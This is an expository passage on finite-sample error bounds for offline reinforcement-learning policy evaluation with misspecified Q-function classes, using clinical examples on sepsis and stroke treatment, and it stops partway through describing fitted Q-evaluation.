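# Finite-sample error bounds for offline policy evaluation with a restricted or misspecified Q-function class

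## The quantity to estimate and the parts of an error bound

Offline policy evaluation means estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of what happened under a different rule. It is most useful when trying out the rule would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and delayed rewards. When there are too many possible situations to list, the estimator has to be restricted to a class of functions that may not contain the right one. A finite-sample error bound limits how far off the estimate can be after a given number of observations.

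One example of offline policy evaluation comes from *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to test whether a computed rule for dosing steroids would do better than the doctors had done. One of ten dose levels is chosen each day for up to seven days. The patient's condition that day is described by 17 variables, such as age, heart rate and blood glucose, and the outcome is scored +1 for survival and −1 for death. No patient received a dose because the rule recommended it, so the rule's value had to be estimated from records of doses that doctors chose for their own reasons.

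The mathematical model for such a study is a Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state, a reward R(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. Rewards are in [0, 1] from here on, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

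A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The target policy π is the one whose value somebody wants (the dosing rule), and the behaviour policy b is the one that produced the data (the doctors). The quantity to estimate is the policy value

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with every action drawn from π.

The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation for a patient who starts in state s, receives action a, and follows the target policy afterwards. Averaging Q over the starting states and the target policy's first action gives J. What makes Q useful is an equation between neighbouring steps. The Bellman operator T turns any candidate function f into

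(Tf)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[f(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from P and a′ from π,

and Q is the only function for which Q = TQ. For any other candidate the difference f − Tf, called the Bellman error, is non-zero somewhere.

The data are n transitions (s, a, r, s′), with each pair (s, a) drawn independently from a data distribution μ. Successive days of one patient violate this independence assumption. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, adopt it as a standard simplification because it lets them apply concentration inequalities (which show that an average of many independent quantities is rarely far from its mean) without tracking the dependence within a trajectory.

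Error bounds also take the process itself as given, which is a strong assumption in practice. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) estimated that a learned treatment rule for 44,894 stroke patients beat the physicians by 0.0069 on the study's reward scale (p = 0.048). After Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome predictable from the patient's condition at admission, the advantage fell to 0.0033, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rhee concluded that the original reward partly measured how sick patients were to begin with, a problem that no theorem about sample size or function classes would have detected.

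### Importance sampling and the horizon

One estimator does without a Q-function class altogether. Importance sampling keeps each recorded trajectory whole and multiplies its total reward by the ratio of the trajectory's probability under π to its probability under b. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves

W = ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ), the product running over the H decisions.

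The average of W times the total reward has exactly the right mean, provided that b gives some probability to everything π might do. The trouble is its spread. If ρ is the largest value of a single ratio, W can reach ρᴴ. Since W is never negative and has mean 1, its second moment is at most ρᴴ as well, and Bernstein's inequality (a concentration inequality that exploits small variance) then gives the bound in Jiang and Xie: with probability at least 1 − δ,

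|Ĵ − J| ≲ (1/(1 − γ)) · √(ρᴴ log(1/δ) / n),

where ≲ hides a numerical constant and n must be at least of the order of ρᴴ log(1/δ). There is no term for the size of a class and none for misspecification, since there is no class. The whole difficulty sits in ρᴴ.

Their example of how wasteful this can be has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step, and the target policy always picks action 1. Each ratio is therefore 2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. W equals 2ᴴ if the behaviour policy picks action 1 at all H steps, which has probability 2⁻ᴴ, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 2ᴴ − 1.

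With H = 20 and 10,000 recorded trajectories, the chance that even one trajectory consists wholly of action 1 is about 1%, so importance sampling will almost certainly return an estimate of 0, whatever the mean reward of action 1. But the same records contain 200,000 steps, about half of them with action 1. Averaging the rewards on those steps estimates the mean reward of action 1 to within about 0.004 at 95% confidence, and multiplying by 20 (ignoring the discount) gives J to within about 0.09 on a scale that runs to 20. Averaging works because all of the roughly one million action sequences pass through the same state, whereas importance sampling makes no use of states.

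*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the variance of importance sampling grows at least exponentially in H under standard mixing conditions, with ratios bounded away from zero and infinity. The growth rate increases with the average divergence between the two policies. The exponential in the upper bound is therefore not due to a loose proof. A common refinement multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that reward's time step. Its variance also grows exponentially when γ is close enough to 1 and the rewards do not shrink toward zero. The paper also gives a two-step problem in which the refinement raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.245.

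For example, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that picks one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. A three-day hospital stay then has 18 decisions, so even ρ = 2 allows weights of about 262,000. The analyst has some choice over the horizon. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) points out that dividing the same stay into shorter steps raises H and therefore the variance.

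The effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision) can be very small even over a short horizon if some treatments are rare. Rhee's stroke problem has only two decisions, but the most common of its six treatments is 35 times as frequent as the rarest, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the actual one. Rhee relied instead on fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates Q by repeated regression, and acknowledged that the regression class might not contain the true Q-function. Q-function methods in general avoid the exponential weight but require an assumption about F.

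### From Bellman errors to an error in J

Suppose an estimator returns some function f. The natural estimate of the policy value is J(f), the average of f over the starting states and the target policy's first action. Its error has an exact expression in terms of the occupancy d, which is the discounted distribution of the state-action pairs that the target policy visits:

d = (1 − γ)(d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …),

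where dₜ is the distribution of the pair at step t under π. For every function f,

J(f) − J = (1/(1 − γ)) · E_d[f − Tf].

The proof is short. Write Pf for the expected value of f at the next pair, so that Tf = R + γPf. One step of the process turns dₜ into dₜ₊₁, and therefore

E_d[f] = (1 − γ) J(f) + γ E_d[Pf].

The average reward under d is (1 − γ)J, by the definition of J. Hence

E_d[f − Tf] = E_d[f] − γ E_d[Pf] − E_d[R] = (1 − γ) J(f) − (1 − γ) J,

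and dividing by 1 − γ finishes it.

The argument holds for any f, F and data. The average on the right is signed, so positive and negative Bellman errors can cancel. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is tight. If the Bellman error is 0.01 at every state-action pair and γ = 0.99, the estimate of J is off by exactly 1.

### Coverage

The identity averages the Bellman error over d, whereas the data carry information about it only under μ. A coverage coefficient C measures the cost of passing from one distribution to the other. Write g for the Bellman error f − Tf and w = d/μ for the density ratio. The result always has the form

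|J(f) − J| ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) · √E_μ[g²],

and there are several legitimate choices of C.

The crudest coefficient is the maximum ratio C, the largest value of w. Since d is nowhere more than C times μ, the mean square of g under d is at most C times its mean square under μ. In the coin-tossing example, C is 2 at any horizon, compared with 2ᴴ for importance sampling.

A finer choice is the second moment, C = E_μ[w²], which comes from writing E_d[g] as E_μ[wg] and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Because w averages 1 under μ, the second moment never exceeds the maximum ratio, and it can be far smaller when w is large on only a few pairs.

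Neither coefficient makes any use of F. Suppose now that every Bellman error is linear in p known features, g = φᵀθ. Then E_d[g] = mᵀθ, where m = E_d[φ] is the mean feature vector under the occupancy. With Σ = E_μ[φφᵀ], the (uncentred) covariance of the features in the data, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

C = mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m.

The data now have to cover a single direction among p, the direction of m.

A one-feature example shows how much the coefficients can differ. Every state-action pair has feature value 1 except a rare pair X, which has value 2. X makes up 1% of the target policy's occupancy. On all other pairs, d and μ are proportional.

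| Share of X in the data | Maximum ratio | Second moment | Mean feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| none | infinite | infinite | 1.02 |

When the mean square of g shrinks like 1/n, the sample size needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C. In the upper row, an analyst who used the maximum ratio would therefore ask for about a hundred times as much data as one who used the mean-feature coefficient. In the lower row, the mean-feature coefficient stays finite only because g is assumed to be linear, so that its values on the ordinary pairs determine θ, and θ determines g at X, which never appears in the data. If g is not linear, the value 1.02 guarantees nothing. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls this coefficient the tightest known for estimating J with linear functions, and adds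 that most of the theory of coverage depends on a condition stronger than having Q in the class.

### What the class can represent

Realizability is the assumption that Q belongs to F. When it fails, the misspecification error is the smallest distance ‖f − Q‖ over all f in F, in a norm that each theorem has to specify. Two common choices are the root mean square under the data, ‖g‖_μ = √E_μ[g²], and the largest absolute value over all state-action pairs.

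In ordinary regression those two notions would be enough. Offline evaluation is harder because no record contains a noisy copy of Q(s, a). A transition contains one reward and one next state, and the quantity r + γf(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π, has mean (Tf)(s, a) for whatever f the analyst plugs in. Methods that regress on this quantity are aiming at Tf, so it helps if Tf lies in F as well. Bellman completeness is the assumption that it does, for every f in F. The inherent Bellman error measures the failure:

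the largest value, over f in F, of the smallest ‖h − Tf‖_μ over h in F.

*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) states both conditions for the related problem of finding the best policy, using squared distances and an operator that takes the best next action. The version here is for a fixed target policy and matches the one in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025).

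For a finite class, completeness implies realizability. If T is applied repeatedly to any member of F, the results stay in F and converge to Q. Because F is finite, the sequence must reach Q, so Q is in F. The converse is false, which matters in practice because fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with unlimited data when only realizability holds.

Enlarging the class affects the two conditions differently. Adding functions can reduce the distance from F to Q but never increase it. However, the class must then also represent the image Tf of each new member f. In a simple example, states 1 and 2 alternate, with one available action, a reward of 0.1 at every step and γ = 0.9, so the true values are Q = (1, 1). The data weight the two states equally, and the candidates are f₀ = (0, 0) and f₁ = (1.5, 0.5). The operator moves f₀ only slightly, to (0.1, 0.1), but it moves f₁ to (0.55, 1.45), because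 each state's new value is the reward plus γ times the other state's old value.

| Class F | Misspecification error | Inherent Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| f₀ | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| f₀, f₁ | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| f₀, f₁, Q | 0 | 0.45 |

Adding f₁ halves the misspecification error but multiplies the inherent Bellman error by more than nine. Even the class that contains Q exactly has a larger inherent Bellman error than the class that contains only f₀.

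In supervised learning, an analyst whose model underfits can try a richer one and expect the best available approximation to improve, or at least not to worsen. Jiang and Xie stress that completeness doesn't work this way, since a richer class can fail the condition even when the smaller one satisfies it. This is one reason why choosing a class is difficult offline. Completeness does hold in some structured problems. If the transition probabilities and rewards are both linear in known features of (s, a), then T maps every function to a linear one, so the class of linear functions is complete. Outside such cases it is hard to know whether the condition holds, because checking it would require T, which the analyst has to estimate.

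### The template bound

Most guarantees for estimating a value function from a class that may be wrong have a common shape, which Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, write for functions of the state alone. For Q-functions it reads

‖f̂ − Q‖ ≤ α · (smallest ‖f − Q‖ over f in F) + εₙ,

where f̂ is the estimate, εₙ the statistical error and α the approximation factor.

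The statistical error tends to zero as n grows. A representative case is the bound that Jiang and Xie derive for J when F is finite and Bellman-complete, using an estimator that minimises an estimate of the Bellman error:

|J(f̂) − J| ≲ (1/(1 − γ)²) · √(C log(|F|/δ) / n).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the range of the values, and the other comes from the Bellman-error identity. C is a coverage coefficient, and the log|F| term arises because the concentration inequality must hold for all members of F at once. For infinite classes, |F| is replaced by a covering number, the fewest functions needed to approximate every member of F. The completeness assumption allows the bound to grow as a power of 1/(1 − γ), whereas the importance-sampling bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

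The other term, α times the misspecification error, does not shrink with more data. With α = 5 and a misspecification error of 0.2, the bound levels off at 1 however many patients join the registry. Least-squares regression can achieve α = 1, the best possible value. In offline value estimation α can be much larger, and for some combinations of features and data distribution no estimator has a finite α even with unlimited data. The value of α also depends on the norm used to measure error, so it is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated.

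The template controls a whole function, but J is one number, so a poor f̂ can still give an excellent estimate of J. In the alternating example, if the process starts in either state with equal probability, f₁ = (1.5, 0.5) gives J(f₁) = 1, the true value, although f₁ is wrong by 0.5 in both states. Its Bellman errors, +0.95 and −0.95, cancel under the occupancy. If the process always starts in state 1, the same function overstates J by 0.5.

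Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári therefore call estimating the function Q strictly harder than estimating the return J. Some uses, such as policy improvement, require an estimate of Q itself. Estimating Q also requires broader data coverage. For J with linear Bellman errors, the data need to cover only the mean feature vector m. To control the mean square of f̂ − Q under some distribution of states and actions, Jiang and Xie require coverage of every feature direction that the target policy visits when it starts from that distribution. The coefficient is then the largest ratio of θᵀΣ′θ to θᵀΣθ over all θ, where Σ′ is the feature covariance under the corresponding occupancy.

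## One-step problems: concentration, covering numbers and volume

Setting γ = 0 removes all rewards after the first. For example, a doctor gives one treatment and records one outcome r between 0 and 1, and Q(s, a) is the mean outcome for a patient in state s who receives treatment a. The Bellman operator T then maps every candidate function f to Q, so completeness and realizability are the same assumption, and the inherent Bellman error equals the misspecification error. Policy evaluation reduces to ordinary regression of r on (s, a), followed by averaging the fitted function over the starting states and the target policy's actions. The analysis is also useful for longer problems, because fitted Q-evaluation runs one such regression per step.

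Least squares picks the member f̂ of F with the smallest average loss on the n records,

L̂(f) = (1/n) Σ (f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − rᵢ)².

Let L(f) be the expected loss of f under the data distribution μ. Any bound on the error of f̂ starts from a bound on the gap between L̂ and L.

### One function, then finitely many

Suppose the analyst fixes f before seeing the data, and f takes values in [0, 1]. The n losses are then independent numbers in [0, 1], and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large gap:

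Pr(|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.014, regardless of the number of states. Jiang and Xie treat the same inequality, written for classification error, as the foundation of supervised learning because it also justifies testing a fitted model on held-out data.

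Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance v, and replaces the bound by

√(2v log(2/δ) / n) + log(2/δ) / (3n).

At the largest possible variance on [0, 1], 1/4, the two bounds agree to within about 1%. At v = 0.01, Bernstein's bound is 0.003. This difference affects how fast the regression error shrinks with n, not just the constants.

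Neither inequality applies directly to f̂, because the data determine which function f̂ is. The member with the smallest L̂ may owe part of its small loss to luck. The standard remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each member of a finite class has failure probability δ/|F|, then with probability at least 1 − δ every member satisfies

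|L̂(f) − L(f)| ≤ √(log(2|F|/δ) / (2n)),

and f̂ is one of them. A million candidates raise the bound from 0.014 only to 0.030, since |F| appears inside a logarithm.

### Nets and volume

Applied directly to an infinite class, the union bound gives no useful bound. One example is the class of linear functions φᵀθ with p features, where ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, θ lies in a ball of radius R, and predictions are clipped to [0, 1] to keep the losses in that range. Predictions from two parameter vectors θ and θ′ differ by at most ‖θ − θ′‖ at every state and action, so it is enough to apply the union bound to an ε-net, a finite set of points such that every θ in the ball lies within ε of one of them.

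The size of the net follows from a comparison of volumes, which *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) carries out for the unit sphere. The same argument works for a ball of radius R:

1. Keep choosing points in the ball that are at least ε away from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every point of the ball is then within ε of a chosen one, so the chosen points form a net.
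2. Draw a small ball of radius ε/2 around each chosen point. These small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius R + ε/2.
3. Volume in p dimensions scales as the p-th power of the radius. If there are N points, N(ε/2)ᵖ ≤ (R + ε/2)ᵖ, and therefore

N ≤ (1 + 2R/ε)ᵖ.

For ε ≤ R, *The minimax risk of truncated series estimators for symmetric convex polytopes* (2012) simplifies this bound to (3R/ε)ᵖ. No choice of net can avoid the exponent p, because the N balls of radius ε around the net points must cover the whole ball of radius R, and comparing volumes gives N ≥ (R/ε)ᵖ.

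Replacing θ with its nearest net point θ′ also adds a discretisation error. Since (f − r)² − (f′ − r)² = (f − f′)(f + f′ − 2r) and all values lie in [0, 1], the two losses differ by at most 2ε. This error can occur in both L̂ and L, for a total of at most 4ε. With p = 20, R = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap for the whole class is as follows.

| ε | Log of net size | Concentration term | Discretisation error | Sum |
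|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 | 0.057 | 0.4 | 0.457 |
| 0.01 | 106 | 0.074 | 0.04 | 0.114 |
| 0.001 | 152 | 0.088 | 0.004 | 0.092 |
| 0.0001 | 198 | 0.100 | 0.0004 | 0.101 |

At ε = 0.01, the concentration term is 0.074 for the class, compared with 0.014 for one function. This is only about five times as large, even though the net has 201²⁰ points. Making the net ten times finer adds 0.014 to the concentration term and removes 0.036 of discretisation error, so the choice of ε matters little once ε is small.

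For classes with no natural ball of parameters, the pseudo-dimension is often more convenient. It is the largest number of points that can be given thresholds so that functions in F produce every pattern of values above and below them. For a linear class it is at most p, whatever R is, and clipping does not increase it. When distance is averaged over the data, the logarithm of the covering number grows at most like the pseudo-dimension times log(1/ε). Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, use the pseudo-dimension to state nearly matching upper and lower bounds for choosing a policy from one-step data.

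None of these counts depends on Q. If F does not contain the true Q, the covering number, the pseudo-dimension and the uniform gap between L̂ and L stay the same, but the smallest value of L on F changes.

### The log-determinant

A net treats all directions in parameter space alike, even those in which the recorded features never vary. For linear functions there is a measure of volume that uses the features themselves. Let

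V = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where λ is the weight of a ridge penalty, a term λ‖θ‖² that analysts add to the squared loss to keep the solution stable. The penalty alone defines the ball of all θ with λ‖θ‖² ≤ 1. With the data included, the corresponding set is the ellipsoid θᵀVθ ≤ 1, which is narrow in the directions that the features explore often. The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to one over the square root of its matrix's determinant, so

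log(volume of ball / volume of ellipsoid) = ½ log(det V / λᵖ).

This logarithm takes the place of log|F|. Suppose that Q = φᵀθ* exactly and θ̂ is the ridge estimate. A standard result then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from θ̂ to θ*, measured as √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ*)), is at most

½ √(2 log(1/δ) + log(det V / λᵖ)) + √λ ‖θ*‖.

In the running example, with λ = 1 and unit-length features spread evenly over all 20 directions, the log volume ratio is 62, compared with 106 for the net at ε = 0.01. If the features vary in only three directions, the log volume ratio drops to 12, while the net stays the same size. The radius in the 20-direction case is about 6.7. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in J is at most this radius times √(C/n), where C is the mean-feature coefficient computed from the recorded features. For C = 1, this bound is about 0.067.

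Now suppose that no linear function equals Q, but one is within η of it everywhere. The determinant stays the same because it depends only on the features, but the bias can increase the radius by as much as η√n. With η = 0.05, this is 5 at n = 10,000 and 50 at n = 1,000,000, while the rest of the radius grows only from 6.7 to 8.5. After multiplication by √(C/n), the bias adds as much as η√C to the error in J at every sample size. Using the linear function in place of Q can add another η.

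### Prior mass and PAC-Bayesian evaluation

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") start from a prior ρ₀, a probability distribution over F that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The analyst then reports a distribution ρ over F, which may depend on the data in any way. A general theorem in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), combined with Hoeffding's inequality, says that with probability at least 1 − δ the average of L(f) − L̂(f) under every ρ is at most

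√((log(2n/δ) + KL(ρ, ρ₀)) / (2n − 1)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far ρ is from the prior ρ₀. If ρ is the prior restricted to some set G of good functions, KL equals log(1/ρ₀(G)), where ρ₀(G) is the prior mass of G. With a uniform prior on a finite class and a single good function, this is log|F| again. With a uniform prior on the ball, and G a ball of radius ε well inside it, the prior mass is the ratio of their volumes, (ε/R)ᵖ, so KL is p log(R/ε), or 92 in the running example. *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2023) uses the same kind of quantity for multi-step problems and obtains the same two special cases, up to constants.

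An informative prior gives a tighter bound. If it assigns mass 1/1000 to G, the complexity term falls from 92 to 7, and the bound falls from 0.072 to 0.031. The bound still holds under a bad prior, but it is wider.

If F is misspecified and none of its members is within ε of Q, then defining G as the set of functions within ε of Q gives it zero prior mass and makes the complexity term infinite. Centring G on the best member of F makes that term finite, and the misspecification then appears in the average loss.

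Milani Fard and colleagues extend the bound to multi-step problems. They bound the squared error of a state-value function, averaged over ρ, by 1/(1 − γ)² times the sum of an empirical squared Bellman error and a complexity term, minus a correction for random rewards and transitions. The analyst must know that correction or estimate it separately. The data come from the target policy, so the result does not address the mismatch between the policy that collected the data and the policy being evaluated.

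The experiments transfer knowledge from one problem to another. The prior centres on a value function from the original problem, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the new estimate depends on it. A weight of 0 ignores the prior, and a weight of 1 gives the standard Bayesian update. The chosen weight is the one that minimises the bound. The test problems are a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a model of epileptic seizures built from recordings of rat brain slices. For the seizure model, the prior was learned under electrical stimulation at 1 Hz. The table gives mean squared errors.

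| New problem | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Selected weight | Error at selected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, stronger acceleration | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Car, different reward | 0.03 | 2.38 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Seizures, 2 Hz stimulation | 0.0044 | 0.0013 | 0.62 | 0.0022 |
| Seizures, no stimulation | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The car results are clear, and the car's motion is deterministic, so the correction term is zero. On the noisier seizure model, the bound avoided the worse extreme both times but did not match the better one.

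### Fast and slow rates

Uniform control of the gap already gives a guarantee for least squares. Since r has mean Q(s, a), the expected loss splits into L(f) = ‖f − Q‖²_μ plus the variance of the noise, which is the same for every f. Let f° be the member of F nearest to Q, and let Δ be the uniform bound on the gap. Because f̂ has the smallest empirical loss, L(f̂) exceeds L(f°) by at most 2Δ, and so

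‖f̂ − Q‖²_μ ≤ ‖f° − Q‖²_μ + 2Δ.

Taking square roots gives an approximation factor of 1 in the norm ‖·‖_μ. This generally fails when γ > 0. For linear value function estimation, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári identify two problem-specific quantities that govern the best possible factor in this norm.

Because Δ shrinks like 1/√n, the statistical part of the bound on root-mean-square error shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Even when Q belongs to F, the smallest Δ in the first table, 0.092, gives a bound of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

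Bernstein's inequality does better if one applies it to differences of losses. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give a short proof for a finite class that contains Q. For each f, define

Z = (f − r)² − (Q − r)² = (f − Q)(f + Q − 2r).

Its mean is D = ‖f − Q‖²_μ. The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance of Z is at most 4D. A function close to Q therefore has a loss difference with a small variance, and its empirical value is correspondingly reliable. With u = log(|F|/δ), Bernstein's inequality and the union bound give, for all f at once,

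D ≤ (average of Z) + √(8Du/n) + 2u/(3n).

For f̂ the average of Z is at most 0. The square root is at most D/2 + 4u/n, and rearranging leaves

‖f̂ − Q‖²_μ ≤ 28 log(|F|/δ) / (3n).

This is the fast rate. For a class with log|F| = 106, the slow bound 2Δ is 0.15 at n = 10,000 records and the fast bound is 0.10, because the fast bound's large constant offsets most of the gain. At n = 1,000,000, the slow bound is 0.015 and the fast bound is 0.001.

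What happens when Q is not in F? Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, compare f with a member of F that lies within η of Q everywhere. The variance of the loss difference then has an extra part of order η², which does not vanish as f improves. For values in [0, 1] their proof gives

‖f̂ − Q‖²_μ ≤ 3η² + 56 log(|F|/δ) / (3n).

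The 1/n remains, but the squared misspecification error is now multiplied by 3. Splitting the square root less evenly brings this factor as close to 1 as desired but increases the constant on the second term. This trade-off matters when η is large and the quantity of interest is the excess risk L(f̂) − L(f°), which measures how much worse f̂ is than the best member of F.

For a convex class (one that contains every weighted average of its members) the excess risk itself shrinks like 1/n, with or without misspecification. The reason is geometric. If f° is the nearest point to Q in a convex set, moving from f° towards any other member f cannot bring one closer to Q. It follows that

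‖f − f°‖²_μ ≤ L(f) − L(f°),

a lemma that *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) uses for the same purpose. The variance of the loss difference is again at most four times its mean, and the earlier proof goes through with f° in place of Q and a covering number in place of |F|. Clipped linear functions do not usually form a convex class, so here the linear example needs unclipped predictions and somewhat larger constants.

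A misspecified class that is not convex can lose the fast 1/n rate. Suppose there is one state and one action, the outcome r is 1 with probability 0.505 and 0 otherwise, and F contains only the constants 0 and 1. The constant 1 has the lower expected squared loss, by 0.01. With n = 10,000, least squares picks the constant 0 whenever fewer than 5,000 outcomes are 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.5005 and n = 1,000,000, least squares still picks 0 about 16% of the time, and the excess risk is then 0.001. A hundred times as much data has therefore reduced the excess risk of a wrong pick by only a factor of ten. The rate is slow because the difference between the two losses, 2r − 1, has variance close to 1 however small its mean is. If F contained all constants between 0 and 1, least squares would return the average outcome, with an expected excess risk of about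 0.25/n, or 0.000025 at n = 10,000.

Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, attribute to earlier work the results that convex classes keep the 1/n rate under squared loss for every data distribution, and that least squares over a non-convex class cannot have such a uniform guarantee. They also show that non-convexity does not slow the rate if the best function in the convex hull of F (the set of all weighted averages of its members) lies in F. If it does not, the analyst can use a method that may choose a function outside F. One such method, the star algorithm, finds the least-squares fit f̂ in F, then minimises the loss over the line segments joining f̂ to the other members. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) obtains fast rates for this method and for least squares over convex classes from a single analysis.

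### Averaging under the target policy

All these guarantees concern the error under μ. With γ = 0, the general coverage bound becomes

|J(f̂) − J| ≤ √C ‖f̂ − Q‖_μ,

with C the second moment of the density ratio. The coefficient multiplies the bias as well as the statistical error, so an approximation factor of 1 under μ becomes √C for J.

A construction in Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy shows that a tighter proof could not remove this. In a version with two treatments, doctors gave treatment B to one patient in 100 and treatment A to the rest. The target policy always gives B, so C = 100. Both treatments have mean outcome 0.5. The class F has two members: one predicts 0.54 for both treatments, and the other predicts 0.50 for A and 0.89 for B. Their mean squared errors under μ are 0.00160 and 0.00152. With unlimited data, least squares selects the second function, which overstates J by 0.39,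 while the first overstates it by only 0.04. The star algorithm does not fix this. If the second function predicts 0.90 for B instead, the algorithm returns the average of the two functions and overstates J by 0.22.

An analyst who knows the density ratio can weight each squared loss by it. The expected weighted loss is the loss under d, which restores the factor 1 for that distribution. In the example the regression then uses only the patients who received B, about 100 out of 10,000, and almost always picks the better function. The statistical error grows because the weights can be as large as 100. (Q-MMR, a more recent method, weights data points in a way that leaves no complexity term.)

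Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy propose disagreement-based regression for the case where d is unknown. It compares the losses of each pair of candidates only on records where their predictions differ by at least 3η, and chooses the candidate with the best worst-case comparison. Two functions that are both close to Q on treatment A are therefore not compared there, so neither can gain an advantage from those records. In the example, the method uses only the records for B and picks the better function. The chosen function's mean squared error under any target distribution is at most 17η² plus a term of order C log(|F|/δ)/n, where C is the maximum ratio. The bias in J is therefore at most about 4.1η, however poor the coverage.

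However, the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, and it requires a member of F that is close to Q everywhere. If F is close to Q only in mean square under μ, no procedure that must return a member of F can avoid the amplification, as the class containing only the second function shows.

Poor coverage can also slow the rate at which the error shrinks, even when Q belongs to F. Nguyen-Tang and Arora describe coverage by a constant C and an exponent ρ, the smallest for which |J(f) − J|^(2ρ) ≤ C‖f − Q‖²_μ for every f in F. The usual coefficient corresponds to ρ = 1. For an example with a larger exponent, suppose the action is a number between −1 and 1, the target policy chooses it uniformly, and each candidate predicts 1 above some threshold t ≥ 0 and 0 below it. The true threshold is 0, and the density of the data just above 0 is proportional to a³. For a candidate with threshold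 t, the error in J is proportional to t, but the mean squared error under μ is proportional to t⁴, so ρ = 2. A squared regression error of order 1/n therefore guarantees an error in J of order n^(−1/4), rather than the n^(−1/2) that ρ = 1 would give. The second moment of the density ratio is infinite in this example, so a bound based on it would give no guarantee.

### Dependent trajectories

Dependence between successive days of one patient affects only the concentration step. The nets, determinants and priors stay the same, but n must be smaller. If patients are independent of each other, the analyst can average the losses within each patient and apply Hoeffding's inequality to those averages. If all 3,070 patients in the steroid study had stayed seven days, treating the 21,490 patient-days as independent would bound the gap for one fixed function by 0.009, whereas using the patient averages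 would bound it by 0.025.

A single long trajectory contains no independent samples, so Milani Fard and colleagues use a version of Bernstein's inequality for Markov chains that replaces the sample size n with an effective sample size, n/‖Γ‖². The matrix Γ measures how strongly the distribution of a later state depends on an earlier one. For independent data, Γ is the identity, with norm 1. If a chain has probability 1/2, from any state, of drawing its next state from one common distribution, their bound on ‖Γ‖ gives an effective sample size of about 430 for 10,000 steps. The effective sample size is smaller when dependence on earlier states fades more slowly, and if ‖Γ‖² grows in proportion to n, the inequality does not guarantee convergence.

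Hospitals may also change their treatment rules in response to earlier outcomes, so the behaviour policy depends on the data. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow for this by using Freedman's inequality, a form of Bernstein's inequality that doesn't require the errors to be independent, only that each has mean zero given the past. The log-determinant bound holds under the same condition on the reward noise.

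## Fitted Q-evaluation: one regression error per step

Fitted Q-evaluation handles delayed rewards by running the one-step regression repeatedly. It starts from some f₀ in F, often the zero function. Each round k = 1, …, K has two steps:

1. For every record, compute a target yᵢ = rᵢ + γfₖ₋₁(sᵢ′, π), where f(s′, π) is the average of f(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the target policy might take in s′.
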